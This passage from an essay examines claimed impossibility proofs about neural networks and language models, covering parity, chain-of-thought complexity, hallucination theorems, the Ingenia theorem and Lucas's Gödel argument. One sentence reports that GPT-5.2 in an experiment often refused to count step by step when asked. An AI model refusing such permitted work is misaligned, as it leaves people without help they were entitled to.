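The theorems themselves gave little reason for despair, because Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had already shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute every logical function. The difficulty in 1969 was that researchers lacked a good way to train the units between the inputs and the output. This difficulty lasted until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, could train such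 networks. Their examples included exclusive-or and parity.

Historians disagree about how much the book contributed to the decline of neural-network research in the 1970s. In the familiar version, it persuaded the main American funders to withdraw their support. Papert later retold this story as a fairy tale, in an essay that appears online as Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. In it, AI built from programs is jealous of her sister, AI modelled on the brain, because both want DARPA's money. She sends Minsky and Papert to kill her sister, as the huntsman was sent to kill Snow White.

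Other historians give the proofs a smaller role. They point out that researchers at the time interpreted them in several ways, and the bleakest interpretation became the official one as the rival school, which wrote programs that manipulate symbols, came to dominate the field's funding and institutions. Some research on neural networks continued throughout the 1970s. Hardware was another obstacle. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay about the episode, argues that early computers saved expensive silicon by reusing one small processor for everything, while a network needs many connections working at once. On this view, better theory would not have brought working networks twenty years earlier. The book probably hastened a decline that had several causes, but nobody can say by how much.

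### One pass through a transformer

Almost all of today's language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a fixed number of layers, typically dozens. Each layer updates every token's list using information from the lists of earlier tokens. It updates all the lists at the same time, so transformers train efficiently on chips that perform many operations in parallel.

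The drawback is that when each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the network can take. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, formalized this limit by proving that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>, provided that the number of bits in its calculations grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. That is enough bits to number every position in the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC<sup>0</sup>* (2024) extends the result to levels of precision far beyond anything practical.

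A problem is in TC<sup>0</sup> if circuits of threshold gates can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number, so it is essentially Rosenblatt's unit with equal weights.

Parity is in TC<sup>0</sup>. A circuit can compute it with one gate that outputs 1 if at least one digit is 1, another that outputs 1 if at least two digits are 1, and so on. The circuit adds the first gate's output, subtracts the second's, adds the third's, and keeps alternating. If the input contains three 1s, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means the number of 1s is odd. The exclusive-or network above is the version for two digits.

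In a shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and gives a list of swaps, and the task is to say where the ball ends up. Anyone can do this by following the swaps in order. The game is in TC<sup>0</sup> with four cups, but probably not with five. If TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than a class called NC<sup>1</sup>, as most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, then no fixed number of layers is enough to solve the five-cup game for lists of every length.

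Merrill and Sabharwal list more important problems that a transformer could not solve exactly in a single pass under similar assumptions, including planning and solving systems of linear equations. They suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, which might be a basic weakness of building ever larger models. They note that the theorem covers only exact solutions for sufficiently long inputs, so a large transformer might solve short cases easily. The theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output before continuing, as every chatbot does.

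### Writing out the steps

A transformer that writes a chain of thought gets another pass through its layers for every token, and each pass can use what earlier passes wrote. To find the parity of 1 0 1 1, it can track whether the number of 1s so far is odd (1) or even (0). It writes 1 after the first digit, 1 after the second, 0 after the third and 1 after the fourth, so the answer is odd. Each step uses only the previous result and the next digit, so the same small calculation works for a thousand digits if the model writes a thousand steps. In the shell game, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap.

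*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it may write for an input of length *n*. The last row of the table comes from the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

| Steps allowed | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
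| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| About *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can decide in one reading, including parity and the shell game |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that any computer can compute |

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied transformers whose precision stays fixed as the input grows, as it does in real models. Without a chain, these are even weaker. They can solve only problems in a class called AC<sup>0</sup>, whose circuits have no gates that count, so they cannot compute parity on long inputs. With *T* written steps, they can compute anything a circuit of *T* gates can, because the model can write down the value of one gate at a time. The researchers also trained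 small transformers on tasks much like the shell game. Those with few layers failed without a chain and succeeded with one.

These results all concern whether suitable weights exist, not whether training will find them. For example, some idealised transformers can compute parity in one pass, but *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how training on long inputs consistently fails to produce such a network. Changing any single digit reverses the answer, and functions this sensitive require weights so finely tuned that training rarely finds them. A chain of thought also removes most of this difficulty.

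Transformers can also get more steps without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which repeatedly send their internal numbers through the same layers. Looping also overcomes the limit on depth, but it leaves no text for people to monitor.

### How many steps a problem needs

Amiri and colleagues proved that the chain of thought needed to remove the limit must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for parity, multiplication, finding a median and finding a path through a graph. Their proof assumes that each attention head, the part of a layer that collects information, takes it from a single position. In their experiments on parity, with inputs of up to 500 digits, a transformer still succeeded when it wrote down only every second or third running tally, but not when it skipped many more.

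Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, obtained similar bounds from a different simplified model, in which only a limited amount of information can cross any point in the text each time the model produces a token. If the chain is too short, two inputs with different answers can give the model the same information at every step. The model then writes the same chain for both and gets one wrong. One problem they study is deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s.

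They also tested commercial models on inputs of different sizes, with 500 examples of each size. With reasoning off, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the input. When they asked it to reason in the visible answer instead, limits of 50 or 100 words hurt its accuracy, while 200 words were enough for two of the three problems at the largest size. On the third, counting 1s, GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or went straight to a wrong total.

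*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a bound that holds however a transformer was trained. Each task has a highest accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach. If a chain of thought raises a transformer above that accuracy, the chain must contain steps that build on one another, and the number of these steps must grow with the input. Small transformers trained on problems like the shell game behaved as predicted. They had perfect accuracy at every length when they had the chain, and chance accuracy when the researchers erased it. The bound does not guarantee that a person could follow the reasoning, because the steps need not be readable.

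Needing a chain of thought that grows in proportion to the input doesn't prevent a model from solving a problem, but long inputs can require a lot of computation because the work per token also grows with the length of the text. However, Tomlinson and colleagues leave tools out of their analysis, and a language model that can run programs can count a million digits with one line of code.

### Compounding errors

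Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a more general argument against autoregressive language models. These models produce one token at a time, each based on the ones before. In slides quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he calls them "doomed" and says that nobody can make them factual.

Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is then (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *e* = 0.01, this is about 37 percent for 100 tokens and 0.004 percent for 1,000. Better training can reduce *e*, but for any *e* above zero the chance falls towards zero as answers get longer. LeCun concluded that the solution was to stop generating answers token by token.

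The arithmetic is right, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that applying it to a real system requires three assumptions. The probability of an error must be the same at every token, errors must be independent, and the model must never recover from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" when he explained the argument in March 2024 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

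The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. Suppose that a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each token, as before, but that once it has gone wrong, it corrects itself with probability 0.1 at each token. In the long run, it must go wrong as often as it recovers, so it is on track about 91 percent of the time (0.91 × 0.01 ≈ 0.09 × 0.1). This figure is the same whether the answer has a thousand tokens or a million.

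An outside checker can do better still. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 has 17 million lines. If each line independently had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance that the whole proof was valid would be about one in 24 million. Lean rejects invalid steps, so Alpöge and Claude could find and replace them, and the finished proof is valid. But LeCun's formula is fairly accurate for a model that must write out a long, exact solution with no checking, as in Apple's experiments with the Tower of Hanoi.

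Like Kambhampati, LeCun also objected that a model spends a fixed amount of computation on every token, and he expected systems that plan their answers to have a very different design. Reasoning models get around this with longer chains of thought, still produced one token at a time. In a debate with the physicist Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, LeCun repeated his criticism of autoregressive prediction and argued that language models lack a basic understanding of physical reality. He may be right about that, but the formula is not evidence for it.

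A version of the argument about training data has the same gap. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter accepts a proof that long outputs drift from the kind of text a model was trained on, but denies that this makes the outputs incoherent or false.

### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination as any departure from a "ground truth" function that assigns the correct output to every possible prompt. They prove that no language model can avoid hallucination entirely under this definition.

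The proof uses a diagonal argument, which Turing also used to show that there are questions no computer can answer. It starts with a table of every language model's answer to every prompt, with the models and prompts each listed in some order. It then defines a truth that differs from the first model's answer to the first prompt, the second model's answer to the second prompt, and so on. In this example, the truth is one more than the answer in bold.

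| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| Model B | 4 | **0** | 9 |
| Model C | 1 | 7 | **3** |
| Truth | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one prompt. A slightly more careful construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many prompts. The proof applies to any list of programs that a computer could produce, regardless of how the models work or what data they learned from.

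Xu and colleagues then argue that hallucination is inevitable for real models too, because their formal world is part of the real world, which is more complicated. This is the weak step, because they construct the correct answers in the proof to contradict the models, while a fact such as the capital of France does not depend on what any model answers. The theorem does imply that no program can answer every possible question correctly, but Turing showed that in 1936.

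The theorem also doesn't show how often people will ask the questions a model gets wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes. Both can be true because a model can be wrong about infinitely many prompts that nobody ever types.

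A model can also decline to answer. Xu and colleagues' definition would count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the truth is something else, although hardly anyone uses the word that way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) describes a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers questions from a fixed list, does calculations with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The system is not very useful, but it shows that hallucinations are avoidable, though with an inevitable trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes.

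Kalai and colleagues offer another explanation of why models hallucinate, with more specific predictions. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has seen. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, roughly another 20 percent probably never appear, by a standard statistical estimate. A model trained only to imitate text should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if its training text contains no errors. When the researchers asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none got the title or the year right.

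Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues recommend deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 90 percent sure, since at 90 percent the expected gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

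Other theorems about hallucination also have problems with their definitions. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a "fact" is any statement that can occur in the source of the training documents. If that source is Wikipedia, a model hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain, even if the statement is a correct proof of a new theorem.

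The proof by Xu and colleagues also applies to a language model combined with a search engine, because the combination is still a computer program. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from their result that models need outside help, such as a system that looks up documents. That is often good advice, but it does not follow from the theorem.

Hallucination remains a problem. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that AI tools may be hallucinating less, but their remaining errors are harder to notice because they sound convincing. How fast hallucination declines depends on training and incentives, and the inevitability theorem does not help predict it.

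### Hallucination Stations

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) apply complexity theory to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions. They start by estimating that a transformer performs roughly *N*² × *d* operations on an input of *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, regardless of the input's content. One small model they measured always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether it was a question about renewable energy or an algebra problem.

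Sikka and Sikka's theorem states that if a prompt contains a task of size *n* whose complexity is *n*³ or higher, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". They cite the time hierarchy theorem, proved by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, which shows that for any given time limit, some problems take longer to solve. They add that agents cannot reliably check each other's work, since checking can also take too long.

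The time hierarchy theorem is correct, but *N*² × *d* is the amount of computation in one pass through the model, and a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. The theorem does imply a minimum length for the chain of thought. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, if a problem needs *t*(*n*) steps and each pass takes about *n*² steps, the chain must have at least about *t*(*n*)/*n*² tokens. For a task that needs *n*³ steps, the chain must be at least proportional to *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 construction shows that a chain of about *n*³ tokens is enough, so the theorem does not make the task impossible.

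Sikka and Sikka briefly discuss reasoning models and say that "intuitively" they do not think these models overcome the limit. One of their reasons is that each step still has the same limited complexity, but a long calculation can consist entirely of easy steps, as the running tally for parity does. Their other reason is that models may write only a limited number of tokens. This is a fair practical objection, and it rules out any task that takes an exponential number of steps, but companies can raise the token limit.

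The examples also have problems. Sikka and Sikka use the ordinary method for multiplying two tables of numbers, which takes about *n*³ operations, but Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969. They also say that, without shortcuts, checking whether a 20-city tour is the shortest means comparing about 10<sup>17</sup> routes. Mathematicians have used shortcuts to prove that a tour of 85,900 points was the shortest. On small tasks, *n*³ is also smaller than the number of operations in a single pass of the model. In a 17-token prompt, *n* can be at most 16, so *n*³ is at most 4,096, while the model performs 109 billion operations.

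Agents can also use tools. An agent that has to multiply two large tables can write a short program and run it for as long as the multiplication takes. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems can reduce these limitations and that several models working together can "obviously achieve higher abilities". Most agents in 2026 are composite systems, so the theorem's claim about agents does not apply to them. They still cannot solve large cases of intractable problems exactly, but no other computer can either. An agent that cannot finish a task can report this instead of making up an answer.

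## Proofs that human-level ability cannot be learned from data

A network that could compute the right answers is useless if training never finds the weights that produce them. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts arguments for doubting language models by whether they imply that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable, unlearnable, beyond what the networks can represent, or not a computation at all. A surprisingly large number are about learning. LeCun, for instance, argues that AI needs an internal model of how the world works. Large enough networks can represent almost any function, so the open question is whether training on text can produce such a model.

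Several theorems limit what anyone can learn from examples. Each is correct, and people have drawn conclusions from each that it does not support.

### Identifying a language and speaking it

In 1967 the theorist E. Mark Gold asked when a learner can identify a language from its sentences alone. In his set-up, a teacher picks a language from a known list and presents its sentences one at a time, in any order, as long as every sentence eventually appears. The learner guesses the language after each sentence. It succeeds if it eventually names the right language and never changes its answer after that.

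Numbers can stand in for sentences. Suppose the possible languages are "all integers", "0 and up", "−1 and up", "−2 and up", and so on. The teacher presents 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner answers "0 and up". The learner must eventually give this answer, or it would fail when the language was "0 and up". The teacher then presents −1 and continues with larger numbers until the learner answers "−1 and up", then presents −2, and so on forever. Every integer eventually appears, so the language is "all integers", but the learner has changed its answer infinitely often. So no learner can succeed with every language on this list. Gold proved the same for any list that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one, which includes most of the classes of grammar linguists were using.

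Children hear plenty of correct sentences but few explicit corrections. Some linguists concluded from Gold's theorem that children must be born knowing much of grammar, and others have cited it as a reason why machines cannot learn language from text. Gold himself mentioned three other possibilities: human languages might belong to a much narrower class, children might receive unrecognised corrections, or the order in which people present sentences might be limited. The last possibility matters a great deal, because in 1969 James Horning showed that a learner can identify a language from a common class of grammars if the sentences arrive at random, with probabilities set by the grammar, rather than from a teacher trying to mislead it.

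A chatbot also needs only to produce valid sentences, not to identify the language. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that producing valid sentences is possible for any numbered list of infinite languages. With the integers it is trivial, because the learner can always name a number larger than any it has seen.

For other lists, their method examines more of the list as time passes. It discards every language that lacks a sentence already presented. It then looks for remaining languages that fit entirely inside every remaining language before them on the list, and it produces a new sentence from the last of these. Eventually the method discards every language listed before the true one that lacks any of the true language's sentences. From then on, the true language passes the test, so the last language to pass is either the true one or one that fits inside it, and the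 new sentence is valid.

This reduces the variety of the learner's output. A learner that always names larger numbers, for example, never names −1, even when −1 is valid. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas proved later in 2024 that, for a broad class of generators, covering the whole language without errors is usually as hard as identifying it. Neither Gold's theorem nor Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sets a limit on how many examples the learner may need, so they give little guidance about real training.

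### No free lunch

Edmonds used the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, to argue that no intelligence is best in every circumstance. For example, suppose a learner sees the correct yes-or-no labels for five of the eight strings of three binary digits and must guess the other three. Those three labels can come in eight combinations. Averaged over all eight, every method, however sophisticated, gets 1.5 of the three labels right, the same as random guessing, because each guess matches exactly half of the combinations.

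This average gives every combination equal weight, and for larger problems nearly all combinations have no pattern. In a typical labelling of all possible photographs, changing one pixel would change the label at random, and learning such a labelling would have no practical use. Real problems have structure, and a learning method does well on them if it has a suitable inductive bias, which is a tendency to favour some rules over others that fit the examples equally well. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, which suits photographs because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the frame.

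Guerzhoy notes in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that whether learning from examples works at all depends on what the universe is like. Showing that it cannot work in our universe requires evidence about our universe, which a theorem about all possible problems does not provide.

### Training three units

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied one of the smallest networks with more than one layer, in which two threshold units feed a third. They proved that deciding whether some choice of weights fits every example in a given labelled list is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for every list.

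Blum and Rivest's theorem is about fitting the worst possible examples perfectly with a network that has barely enough units, so it does not show that training a network with billions of weights is hopeless. They also described a case in which training becomes easier with a more powerful network. Modern networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training examples, so many settings of the weights fit, and training usually finds one. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks to reproduce random labels for 50,000 small photographs without a mistake, though those networks had learned nothing that would help with a new photograph. The theorem does not address the harder question of whether training produces a program that works on new cases.

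### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that nobody can make human-level AI by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a program could in principle behave like a person, but their theorem is about how long it would take to find that program.

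The proof concerns an imagined engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. The engineer can collect error-free examples of human behaviour and use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation *s*, described by a string of at most *n* binary digits, with something a person did in it. The distribution *D* gives the probability of each pair. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>*s*</sub> is the subset that people might show in situation *s*.

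The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to use examples from *D* to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the chance of picking a human behaviour at random. The engineer must find such a program with probability at least δ(*n*). Both ε and δ may be very small, but each must stay above 1/*n*<sup>*d*</sup> for some fixed *d* once *n* is large.

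This is an extremely low standard. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours, of which people might show five in any given situation, and *n* is 1,000. A random choice is right 5 percent of the time. If ε and δ are both 1/*n*, the program has to be right 5.1 percent of the time, and the engineer has to find such a program only once in a thousand attempts.

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of examples, each of which is a string of *n* binary digits with a label of 0 or 1, together with a size limit *k* and a promise that one of two things is true:

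- Some fast program of size at most *k* predicts every label correctly.
- No program of size at most *k*, fast or slow, is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*n*<sup>*c*</sup></sup>, where *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

With *c* = 1/2 and *n* = 10,000, the advantage over a coin flip in the second case is at most 1/2<sup>100</sup>, or less than one part in 10<sup>30</sup>. The problem is to decide which case holds.

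Ciphers show why it is hard to tell whether labels can be predicted perfectly or not at all. Suppose each label is the first digit of the string after encryption with AES under a secret key. A short program that contains the key predicts every label, but as far as anyone knows, the labels look like coin flips to anyone without the key. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. The impossibility theorem therefore depends on the belief that no fast algorithm, even one that uses randomness, solves NP-hard problems.

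Now suppose that somebody had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method examples from the source, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If each attempt succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is less than one in 20,000.
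4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program beats chance.

If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly find a program that beats chance at some point. If no program of the permitted size beats chance, the method cannot find one. The procedure therefore tells the two cases apart quickly and is nearly always right, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

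### Decoys

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They say the same of substantial parts of a mind, such as language, reasoning and perception. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human only in undemanding tests, and argue that improved versions will still be wrong in exponentially many situations. They want psychologists to stop treating such systems as models of people and instead use the theory of computation to analyse ideas about the mind.

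They also use the theorem against companies that call human-level AI inevitable, arguing that anyone who says this must have a tractable procedure that provably finds it. It is fair to ask these companies for good reasons, but a forecast that something will probably be built does not need a proof. Nobody had proved in advance that DeepMind's training would produce a program able to beat Lee Sedol.

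Van Rooij and Guest, two of the researchers, repeated the conclusion in a 2026 article for psychologists. The preprint, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, states that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI, and that current systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour in any reliable way. The published version changed "cannot possibly" to "cannot realistically" and limited the claim to reliability across all domains. When the article appeared, Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quoted van Rooij making a stronger claim, that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition", even with astronomical resources.

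Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would not support a "never" of this kind, because enough resources would still solve an intractable problem. It would not support the comparison with the sun either, because it describes how the required resources grow as situations become more complex but gives no running time for situations of any particular size.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy posted his reply in November 2024, and *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published the reply in 2026. His main objection is that *D* changes meaning. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof *D* can be any samplable distribution, meaning one from which a computer can draw examples in polynomial time.

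The proof needs this change at step 1, where the learning method receives examples that may have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour perfectly might fail completely on encrypted strings. The procedure would then give wrong answers to Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. Guerzhoy found that the appendix to the original paper requires the method to work "regardless of the distribution".

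The proof can work with that requirement, but it shows only that some functions that are easy to compute cannot be learned efficiently from examples. Computer scientists have known this in outline since Leslie Valiant founded the modern theory of learnability in 1984. In Valiant's framework, a learning algorithm must work for every distribution of examples. *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (2025) calls this a notable strength, because a guarantee for every distribution covers whichever one occurs in practice. But the same requirement makes an impossibility proof weak, because the proof shows only that every method fails on some distribution, which may never occur in practice.

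To show that the proof was flawed, Guerzhoy applied it to ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which a neural network did so well in 2012. Every step still works when "situation" is replaced with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", because the proof uses no facts about people. Learning to label these photographs would then be intractable, yet networks have done it. Even if they succeeded by luck, the proof applies just as well to deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is certainly easy to learn.

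The proof does not account for much of the structure in human behaviour. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, for instance, and people rarely write random strings of letters. Nobody has shown that this structure makes human behaviour easy to learn, but a proof that it is hard to learn would have to take the structure into account, because a hard family of problems can contain easy members, as with the theorems about protein folding.

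Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the real difficulty of learning from people, but it is not one. They reason that a real engineer has worse data and needs a much better program than Dr. Ingenia does. Those differences do make Dr. Ingenia's task easier, but requiring the method to work on every samplable distribution makes it harder, and the paper does not prove that the task is easier overall.

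Language models also cast doubt on the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that existing systems "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". The text so far can be treated as the situation, and the next token as the behaviour. A model typically has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, so even if 1,000 of them were plausible at a given point, a random choice would be plausible only 1 percent of the time. Language models choose a plausible token nearly every time, since otherwise their answers would be gibberish. This does not refute the theorem, which concerns situations of unlimited length, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that real systems cannot do slightly better than chance. Human life involves much more than text, but van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to language alone too.

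### Possible repairs

No detailed reply seems to have appeared, and the 2026 article repeats the theorem without discussing the objection. Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and colleagues attach importance to their distributions being samplable, which excludes any that would be too hard for a computer, or presumably a brain, to produce. But this restriction is not nearly enough, because a computer can easily produce encrypted strings, or sentences with their words in random order, and neither is typical human behaviour.

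A better defence might be that people can follow instructions. If a person can carry out any algorithm, human behaviour includes the output of algorithms that are impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people have small working memories and need pen and paper for long calculations. If the training data include what they write down, learning may become much easier. People may also use only algorithms that are close to known ones, whose code could also be in the training data.

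If the data leave out the written steps, the task can become impossible for uninteresting reasons. Suppose somebody encrypts messages by combining each letter with a random letter from a secret, single-use pad. Without the pad, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict the result, so this failure would not put the machine below human level.

Guerzhoy makes a less convincing argument in the 2026 paper. Physical processes on Earth produced people who use language. If producing such beings were intractable unless P = NP, he reasons, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Sceptics who assume that P ≠ NP would therefore be assuming much of what they want to prove. But evolution may have faced an easy case of a hard problem. Solving one case does not show that P = NP, just as finding the shortest tour of 85,900 points did not. Evolution also didn't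 work from recorded examples of human behaviour, so its success is not direct evidence about AI-by-Learning.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machine learning can reach human level. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable, and he allows that nobody may ever find a suitable inductive bias.

### What a successful proof would need

Researchers have proved that some well-defined tasks are impossible for particular kinds of learner. In the subset parity problem, somebody secretly chooses some positions in a string of *n* binary digits. The label of each string is 1 if the chosen positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees random strings with their labels and has to predict the labels of new strings. The blog post *The subset parity learning problem* describes an accessible proof that gradient-based learning,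 which improves a program through many small adjustments, cannot solve this problem in polynomial time.

With 100 digits there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible subsets. A guess that is wrong about one position predicts exactly half the labels correctly, just like a guess that is wrong about fifty. The program's accuracy therefore gives almost no indication of whether a small adjustment has brought it closer to the answer. But ordinary algebra finds the subset easily. Each labelled string gives one equation about which positions belong to the subset, and slightly more than 100 random strings are usually enough to solve for all of them.

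A comparable proof about human-level AI would first need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and a definition of "human-like" that does more than stand for an arbitrary function. Human behaviour also changes over time, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith base a separate argument against machine intelligence on this fact. The definition of "human-like" would have to allow for abilities that match or exceed ours without resembling them, whereas AI-by-Learning counts a brilliant chess move that no person would make as a failure.

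The proof would then have to show that the hard cases come up often enough in ordinary human behaviour to matter. One way would be to reduce a problem that is hard on average to predicting things people commonly do. People would also have to be able to handle the hard cases themselves, which they can't do with messages encrypted with somebody else's secret pad.

Inductive bias is probably the greatest obstacle to such a proof. If a program that behaves like a person exists, then so does a "learning method" that ignores its examples and outputs that program, so no proof can rule out every method for one fixed distribution. Learning theorists avoid this by studying large families of targets and requiring one method to succeed on all of them, but an engineer only needs a method that works for the people who actually exist. A proof would have to show that nobody could find such a method, even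 using everything known about language, brains and the physical world.

The proof would also have to cover models that learn by trial and error and use tools, as well as models that only imitate human text. Finally, a forecaster would need to know how many resources learning actually requires for situations as complex as the ones people face.

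## Arguments that intelligence is beyond any machine

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that some program could in principle behave like a person, and argue only that nobody could find it in a realistic time. Other critics go further. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from a theorem of logic that no machine can do everything a mind can do, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two widely read books. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that the mind is too complex for anyone to capture in a program. If either argument is sound, no new method will produce a machine that can do everything a mind can do.

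### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a list of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them, exact enough for a computer to check any derivation. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers ordinary arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about whole numbers.

Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He could then write a statement of arithmetic, *G*, that amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". If the system proved *G*, it could also prove by arithmetic that *G* has a proof, which is the opposite of *G*. A consistent system therefore cannot prove *G*. Since *G* is the claim that it has no proof, *G* is true.

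This reasoning shows that if the system is consistent, then *G* is true. The same reasoning can be written as a proof within the system, so the system can prove this conditional statement. If it could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove *G*, which no consistent system of this kind can do. This gives Gödel's second theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

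### Lucas's argument

Lucas applied the first theorem to minds in three steps:

1. A machine has a limited number of kinds of operation and follows definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a statement *G* that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that *G* is true.

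The person can do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind. An engineer could add *G* to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a different machine with a *G* of its own. Even a machine that kept adding such statements by rule would still miss one. Lucas compared the argument to a game in which his opponent must move first by naming a specific machine.

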